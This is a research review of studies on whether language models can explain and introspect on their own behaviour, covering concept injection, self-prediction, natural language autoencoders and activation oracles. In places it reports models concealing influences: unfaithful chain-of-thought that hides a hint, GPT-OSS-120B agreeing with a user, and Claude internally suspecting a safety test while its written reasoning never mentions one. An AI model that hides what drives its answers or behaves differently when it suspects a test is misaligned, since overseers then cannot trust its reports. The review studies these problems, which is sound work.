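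Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but size may matter more when the task is to edit text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit a film review just enough to reverse their own judgement of whether it was favourable. A second task used pairs of sentences, where the model judged whether one followed from the other. The share of edits that reversed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the edits generally stayed close to the original.

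The film reviews are probably an easier test of self-knowledge. Changing "terrible" to "great" would reverse almost any reader's judgement, so a model can succeed by understanding reviews without knowing anything particular about itself. The researchers also couldn't check whether a model had found the smallest edit, because nobody can list every possible review.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried having the model name the key evidence before it edited the text. This made the edits smaller and the explanations more plausible, since the edits more closely matched the words that human annotators had marked as important. But the explanations were also less faithful, because the edits reversed the model's answer less often.

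### Supplying the fact a model said was missing

A model sometimes explains a choice by naming something that a rejected option lacks. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons by adding the missing fact and asking again. The options were possible quiz answers, such as films and people, each with a short profile. The same method could in principle test a model that rejects a job applicant for lacking a qualification.

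One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying the director had died in 2010, and Llama switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. The added sentence came from another film's profile and wasn't true of this one. Llama did not switch when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, or when either sentence went into the profile of a third film. The stated reason apparently affected the answer, though the reasoning was poor, since *The Hole in the Wall* wasn't one of the two films in the question.

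In the main run, three small open models answered 387 such questions with four options each. In 25 cases the model moved to the rejected option after the relevant sentence but not after the irrelevant one, and in 7 cases the reverse happened. The odds ratio is 3.57 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26), and the effect remained statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 comparisons. But in about nine cases out of ten, it made no difference which of the two sentences Rastogi added.

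The effect was weaker in two other comparisons. The counts for a second set of three models were 10 and 6, too small to support a conclusion. When the original three models had six options per question, the counts were 32 and 15, a difference that was not statistically significant after the correction.

The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, an irrelevant sentence moved the model towards the option it had named as rejected but not towards the third option in 36 cases, and the reverse happened in 9. The rejected option is often the runner-up, so almost any disturbance may be enough to change the choice, which makes the irrelevant sentence an essential control. The relevant sentences also read more naturally than the irrelevant ones, and when Rastogi compared only the pairs closest in fluency, the main effect was no longer significant.

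Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original choice. A failure to switch wouldn't settle this either, because an option can have more than one fault. A simpler check found that about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model said was missing.

Measurement errors can change the outcome of a study like this. Rastogi's software at first misread 17.1 per cent of the responses that could be checked, recording an option as chosen when the model had rejected it. If the error had not been corrected, the study would have reported six significant effects instead of four.

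### Training models to explain themselves

Standard training doesn't directly reward a model for predicting its own behaviour, so several groups have tried adding such a reward. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) start with a question such as why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy, but if the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. The model receives a reward of 1 if its explanation follows this rule and 0 otherwise.

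They scored the results by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer. If the model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the rest, the correlation is

(40 · 40 − 10 · 10) / (50 · 50) = 0.6

A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets no credit on this measure. Two models with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored near zero before training. When the insertion was a user's opinion about the answer, training raised their scores to 0.664 and 0.607.

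Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but their explanations still didn't mention the influence. Detecting an influence and mentioning it in an explanation seem to be separate skills.

The training carried over to new sets of questions, but hardly to new kinds of insertion. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on random words, scored only 0.178 on user opinions, and the other combinations did no better. The researchers labelled which insertions were influential by testing each model before training, and didn't update the labels as the model changed. They warn that part of the improvement may come from the models' answers drifting towards the old labels.

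*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a model when its reasoning lets another model predict its answer to a changed question. In the main setting, the original question contains a hint and the changed question doesn't. When the reasoning leads the other model to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites it to state how the hint influenced its answer. Training then makes reasoning like the rewritten version more likely and reasoning like the original less likely.

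This worked well for hints. On one set of questions, the share of influenced answers that the other model could detect from the reasoning rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. The method also worked much better than instructing the model to be faithful. In one question, the user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut after he had said he was saving it, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed and gave its own reasons. After training, it wrote that it would normally call this wrong but would adjust its answer to match the user's view. Its reasoning was more faithful, but its answer was no better because it still agreed with the user.

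Training raised the score, which combines detections and false alarms, from 34 to 72 per cent for hints in favour of an option but only from 53 to 57 per cent for hints against one. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The other model's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets that was because the answers had become more predictable rather than because the reasoning was more informative. Neither kind of training improved performance on the other kind of case. Hase and Potts suggest that models may need training on a wide variety of cases before they explain themselves faithfully in general.

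## Whether models notice concepts inserted into their own activations

A model's description of its own thoughts proves little by itself. Its training text is full of people saying what they are thinking, so it can produce a convincing description whether or not anything inside it matches. In introspection, the internal state causes the report, but a confabulated report could use the same words. Asking the model more questions wouldn't reveal the difference, because it could make up those answers too.

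Researchers have tried to get around this problem in two ways. One is to check whether a model knows things about itself that a well-informed outsider can't work out. The other is to put a known concept into the model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

### Models that predict themselves

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can learn the fact in a way that outsiders can't. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Looking Inward* by asking models about what they would say. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its reply would be if it had to continue the words "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

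Researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so the gap doesn't reflect general ability. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4 per cent) than Llama predicted it (36.6 per cent). When GPT-4o was given more examples of Llama's behaviour, its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent.

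Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's replies. Although they gave it no new training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old (35.4 against 21.7 per cent). The model was evidently using something besides the examples it had seen.

The researchers suspect that the model simulates itself, working out what it would say and then reading off the second letter. This would give it privileged access to its answer but not to how it reached that answer. Claude could predict that its answer to 36 + 59 would end in 5 just by doing the sum, without representing anything about the two paths it uses to add.

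The failures support the same conclusion. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of a reply, any better than by guessing the most common result. They probably can't simulate a long reply in one pass through their layers. The test closest to asking a model what influences its answers was predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's advantage in predicting its own behaviour disappeared here too. It was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time.

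Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, offer a rival explanation of results like these, based on tests of 21 open models. A model predicts other models better the more similar they are to it, so it may predict itself best because it is most similar to itself. They found no advantage for self-prediction beyond this effect. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports privileged access in frontier models, though the ability doesn't carry over easily from one task or model to another. The same dispute applies to the modest advantage that models' own explanations had over outsiders' in the prediction tests.

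### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took the more direct route, which goes by the name of concept injection. To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey asked Claude to talk about bread, recorded the activation just before it replied, and subtracted the average activation for about 100 other words:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(w) over the other words w

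What remains roughly represents bread. Lindsey then added it to the activation h at one layer of the model, with a strength α, while Claude read a question and replied:

h → h + α · v(bread)

In the prompt, researchers told Claude that they would inject a "thought" in half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The prompt was the same with or without the injection, so Claude couldn't infer the answer from its wording.

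Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. It must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. Claude can accurately call itself a transformer because its training text included that fact, but that report isn't grounded. The state must also influence the report internally, not through the model's output, which rules out a model that infers it is thinking about bread because it has been writing about bread. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state it reports, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation.

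The last condition is why the question is worded oddly. If Lindsey had asked what Claude was thinking about, an injection that only pushed it to say "bread" would have produced a correct answer. That push doesn't by itself make Claude answer "yes" when asked whether there is an injected thought. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and the older models did worse. With no injection, the publicly released models never falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to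 about 3 per cent.

The 20 per cent is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength. It also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection. Lindsey also made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections didn't make Claude say yes more often, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't seem to explain the result.

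### Recalled and intended states

Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an injected concept with the text they are reading. Lindsey injected the concept while the model read the words of an unrelated sentence, and asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word came to mind. All the Claude models did well above chance at distinguishing the concept from the text.

In a third experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but filled in its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually said it was an accident. Claude more often said it had meant the word if Lindsey had injected the pattern for bread while Claude was reading the sentence. Injecting the pattern after the word "bread" had no similar effect. Claude apparently used its activations from before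 the reply to judge whether it had meant the word.

Claude then made up a false reason why bread had come to mind, although its claim to have meant the word depended on a real internal state. So a model can have some access to a state and still confabulate about its cause.

In another test, Lindsey told Claude to think about aquariums while copying out a sentence. Claude's activations matched the pattern for aquariums more closely than when it was told not to think about them. This shows some control over internal states, but Lindsey notes that this may not require introspection. The test of intentions worked best at an earlier layer than the test of injected thoughts, which suggests that Claude has several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect its activations.

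### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Opus 4.1 is now an old model, and outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because only Anthropic can change its activations. They have run similar tests on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its coherent replies and Llama in up to 31.7 per cent. Neither reported one in the few dozen trials without an injection.

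However, neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8 per cent were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should have resembled that concept, but they didn't. Even the correct answers may not show access, since an injection that continues during the reply makes the model more likely to say the word anyway. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply, Qwen identified far fewer concepts.

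Some claims to detect an injection may also come from a tendency to agree with strange questions. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time to detect the feeling of having hands. It said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so the tendency doesn't explain all of its claims to detect them. In smaller models, it may. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say yes to any question, and that this accounted for the whole effect.

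Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a correct report in Lindsey's trials could mean either "someone altered my activations" or just "something about my state is unusual", because the two were always true together. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Both models, and Gemma 3 27B, also failed to tell the cases apart when the choices were an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither.

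Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They compare this with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold. The program would be reliable without representing its own states in any interesting sense. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, disagree about the definition of introspection. They count anomaly detection as introspection if an internal change causes the report and the report isn't a direct translation of that change. Even under this broader definition, a model that detects an anomaly may be unable to identify it.

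Studies of the mechanism are consistent with this. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found "gate" features in Gemma 3 27B that normally make it answer no when asked about an injected concept. An injection activates many other features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer yes. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Naming the concept relied mostly on separate mechanisms in later layers. Zou and colleagues asked three smaller models to report which of ten words the researchers had altered. One group of attention heads, which move information between positions, affected whether the models reported a change, and another helped select the word. When the researchers pointed the second group at a different word, that word became the models' most common answer.

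The low rates may partly reflect how developers train models to talk about themselves. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues found that the ability to tell the difference came from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. But training also seems to make models deny having thoughts too readily. Removing the pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

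Prompting can also raise detection rates. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model on concept injections that had ended before it answered. Macar and colleagues report that adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised the model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent. The 20 per cent detection rate for Opus 4.1 is therefore not an upper limit.

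In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal states of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the chance that an altered run got a stronger "yes" than an unaltered one was 0.5007, almost exactly the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zou and colleagues got much better results from models of similar size, but they had picked the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best.

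Ferrara's models nevertheless contained information about whether their activations had been changed. In the two models where Ferrara checked this most carefully, a simple classifier could detect changes from the activations with 95.8 and 75 per cent accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. People may therefore learn more about a model's internal state by reading its activations, perhaps with a model trained to describe them, than by asking it.

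### Reports that change with the wording

An experimenter can also check whether a model's self-reports respond to things that shouldn't matter, without changing its activations. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. At each step, the models rated their own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

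The models could also call a tool described as resetting their internal processing and being useful when they noticed strain. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. After calling it, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average. GPT-5.1 showed the smallest drop, 0.38 points, and Gemini the largest, 1.52. A tool described as only checking the system's status had much less effect.

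The drop came mainly from the wording of the description. Ratings fell by 1.29 points when the description was soothing but the message was neutral. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when Szeider told them to ignore such language and report only on task progress. Models may have called the tool when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway, but ratings also stayed lower over the whole session than in runs with the neutral tool.

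Only the state of the task stayed fixed when the reports changed. The model's activations changed too, because it was reading different words. Szeider didn't measure activations, and acknowledges that the models may have been accurately reporting an internal state that the description had altered. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. To find out whether they were also inaccurate reports of an internal state, a researcher would have to identify that state in the activations and see whether it changed with the ratings.

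### From noticing a concept to explaining an answer

Even a model that detected every injected concept might be unable to explain how it added 36 and 59 to get 95. An injected concept doesn't fit with the rest of what the model is processing, and the mechanism in Gemma responds to such disturbances. When Claude adds these numbers by its two paths, nothing unusual happens, so an anomaly detector would not respond. Explaining an answer also requires identifying how the model's internal states affected it. A model could correctly report that it was representing a professor's opinion and still not know whether that opinion had changed its answer.

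Passing these tests may also require less access than it appears to. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which sentence it was. Early in training the model was guessing, but a simple classifier could already identify the sentence from the activations 98.3 per cent of the time. By the end of this training, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. Even when the model's weights were still random, before any training, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of 11 per cent. A strong injection is easy to detect in the activations, but the steps by which a model normally reaches an answer may be harder to detect.

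A better test would change something the model used to reach its answer. For the sum, researchers could suppress Claude's last-digit path, write in the answer 95 themselves, and ask Claude how it got there. If its account changed to match, the cause would have to be the internal state, since the text would be identical. Researchers would also need to make an equally disruptive change elsewhere in the model, to check that disruption alone didn't change the account.

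Researchers can also check whether a model's decision and its report about that decision rely on the same parts of the model. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a Qwen model to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as a man picking a washing machine. Each character was assigned random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training examples included the correct choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

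After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well, but the preference weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices implied. After 3,000 steps, the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. The information about preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that produce words may be able to use it.

Atkinson and colleagues then used the two versions to build 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on one new character. In each pair, one model reported its weights accurately and the other didn't, though both chose well. For each model they measured how much each component contributed to the choices (the list d) and to the reports (the list r), and compared the two:

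similarity = (d · r) / (|d| |r|)

A value of 1 would mean that the components mattered in the same proportions for both tasks. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Evidence like this could connect a self-report to the process it describes without anyone having to check whether the report is true.

The result comes from a narrow setting. All the models that reported accurately were built on the same version of the original model, so something else about that version could explain part of the difference. The reports also cover less than a full explanation would. A model that has stored the fact that a character dislikes noise can use it both to choose a washing machine and to state the character's preferences. It would then correctly report what mattered to the choice, but it might still be unable to describe how it combined noise with price.

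## Turning a model's activations into English: natural language autoencoders

A classifier can sometimes detect information in a model's activations that the model fails to report, but only the kind of information it was trained to detect. An investigator who wants to know why a model did something odd may not know what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes an activation in English without anyone specifying what to look for. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, the compressed version is a short text that people can read.

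A modified copy of the model writes this text, so the text is a post-hoc explanation from an outside tool rather than a self-explanation, although the copy starts with all of the model's knowledge.

### The round trip

The researchers choose one layer of the model, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and make two copies of the model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one word and writes four or five snippets describing the activation. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the chosen one. It receives the snippets but not the activation, and produces a new list of numbers. If the snippets capture what was in the activation, the new list should be close to the original.

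Training tries to shrink the average squared distance between the two:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text, AR(z) is the reconstruction, and E means the average over many activations. To judge the result, the researchers compare this error with the error from ignoring the text and always guessing the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

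If the error is 3 and always guessing the average would give an error of 10, the fraction is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with each training step moving its output a little closer to the original activation. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, because its output is a sample of words and the error can't be traced back through it in the same way. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

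### Keeping the text readable

This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the reconstructions improved. The verbalizer could also quote the passage the model was reading.

The researchers prevented this mainly by giving both copies a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This stage alone brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, they also penalized the verbalizer for drifting from how it wrote after the warm start. They measured this drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,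 which captures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

After full training, the fraction reached 0.6 to 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the copies were probably not relying on a hidden code. The fraction measures only how close the reconstructed activations are to the originals, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of a description is true.

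The method takes a lot of computation. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that researchers can reuse an NLA trained for one model on lightly retrained versions of it, with little loss in variance explained.

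### A rhyme, a change of language and a rigged tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried the tool on a case where they already had a good idea of the answer. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude tends to end the next line with "rabbit". Earlier circuit tracing had found that Claude plans this rhyme before it starts the second line. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

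To test whether this state affected the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then added Δ to Claude's activation at the line break, as in concept injection. When Δ was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit". It switched to the new rhyme about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common, and some of the other lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

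The tool also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian when the user had written only in English. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found the same pattern in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. This led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found foreign-language prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

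In another case, the descriptions came closer to explaining how a model reached an answer. A user asked Claude to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it called the tool and had then gone back to that result. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the question, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

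### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading. For a passage on the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims stayed about equally common throughout training. This is surprising because deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training should have favoured true claims. The difference was probably too noisy to affect training much.

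The descriptions were more reliable about general themes than about names or quotations, and a claim was more reliable if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and using them as hypotheses to check by other means.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a reward for a short period at the end of training. Another model checked each description against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Applying the reward throughout training worked less well because the verbalizer learned to write vague descriptions. For a passage about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the version rewarded throughout described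 only an academic event, probably at a university.

This reward couldn't correct claims about the model's own processing. The checking model could compare a description with the passage and its likely continuations, but it couldn't check a statement about what the model under study was planning, so such claims didn't affect the reward.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score is the wrong kind of evidence for claims about processing, because a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the model is doing. They imagine describing a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false claim that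 the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

They accept that words about a state's role can affect the reconstruction. Those words then raise the score if they bring the reconstruction closer to the original activations, whether or not the claim is true. The deletion experiments don't address this problem because they tested only claims about the input text.

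Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no score based on reconstruction alone can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. If the verbalizer swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be unchanged, but a person reading the text would get the opposite message.

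Experiments also suggest that the score can improve while the text becomes less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reconstruction kept improving throughout training, but after early gains the descriptions became worse at revealing when a passage had been written and how the model might have solved a maths problem. Even the maths test checked only whether a description named a *plausible* method, not whether the model had used it, so a judge might well accept "carry the 1" as an account of how Claude adds 36 and 59.

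The objection is weaker against the interventions. In the rhyme experiment, editing the activation at the line break changed the last word of a line Claude had not yet written. This result is evidence about what the state does as well as which state it is. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made Claude more likely to write about mice.

Another experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, using a system prompt that indicated even numbers would earn a reward. Claude usually gave an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised and applied the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, although the edit had only replaced reward with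 penalty.

They conclude that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt, so the state could represent instructions rather than a belief. But either way, Claude answered 42 partly because of what it represented about the reward, which is most of what someone asking for the reason would want to know. The result also seems fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered Claude's behaviour and the effect did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

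The Russian replies leave more room for doubt. The faulty data explains where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't confirm the descriptions, in which Claude suspected the user was a native Russian speaker. Claude might only have learned to associate certain turns of phrase with Russian replies.

The objection is strongest where nobody can check the claim directly. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude had a chance to blackmail an engineer. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the NLA's descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in writing. The signs tended to become less common when the researchers made the prompts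 more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if Claude's internal state registered only that a prompt looked artificial.

They recommend keeping NLAs but labelling each claim about a state's role as untested until someone has edited the claim, steered the model with the resulting difference in the reconstructed activation, and seen the predicted change in behaviour. The reconstructor makes this fairly easy, so their criticism is a reason to test many more claims the way Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the rhyme.

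### Answering questions about activations

Another way to make descriptions accurate is to train a model on questions with known answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in activations and a question, and to answer in words. Most of the questions were about text the researchers could see, for example whether a review was favourable, what instructions a chatbot had received, or which words came just before the activation.

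They then tested the oracles on information that was not in the text. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave each model only a name, such as Maria Silva. When asked about details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35 per cent. The open models themselves could answer such questions correctly more than 80 per cent of the time.

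An oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether Claude thinks the user is Russian might guess yes from the question alone. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted provides stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent.

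Improvements since then have been modest. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and gave the oracles activations from more layers, which made them more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained specifically on a model with a secret word sometimes became unable to report the word, even though it could still be recovered from the activations and an ordinary oracle could name it.

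### Training on the results of interventions

A model doesn't learn what caused an answer from questions about a review or a system prompt. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to teaching this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran three kinds of experiment on a fixed target model and trained other models, called explainers, to predict the results.

In one task, the explainer had to describe what kind of text activates a given feature, for example "city names". In another, the researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", replaced one of its activations with the corresponding activation from "Rome is the capital of", and asked the explainer whether the output would change and to what. In the third, they deleted part of a question, such as "Hint: B", and asked how the target's answer would change. To answer correctly in the last two tasks,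 the explainer has to make a true claim about cause and effect, which the NLA's reconstruction score doesn't require.

Li and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B explains itself better than other models can explain it. The table gives scores out of 100 on the feature task, first for features held back from training and then for whole activations, a kind of input the explainers had not been trained on.

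| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The copy of the target did better than Qwen and the much larger Llama, especially on whole activations. Li and colleagues found signs of the same advantage on the other two tasks. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, did as well as the copy, so the advantage may come from a similar internal format rather than from access that only the model itself has. In line with this, the larger Llama had scored only 63.9 and 12.6 before the researchers trained a component to translate the target's activations into the larger model's format.

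Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. They trained a copy of the model to explain the original, and that training made the copy a different model.

### Whether the descriptions add anything to the text

A model's activations contain a lot of information about the text it has read. A tool that recovers this text and then reasons about it could give an impressive answer without revealing anything about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by giving the describing model the original text in place of the activations. On some standard tasks, the activations gave no advantage over the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model with the full text would do well on all five of their main tests.

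NLAs can reveal knowledge that a model has but can't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of the writer of an English essay. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, which leaves less for an NLA to add. Researchers would need harder questions to find out whether NLAs reveal hidden knowledge in a model that strong.

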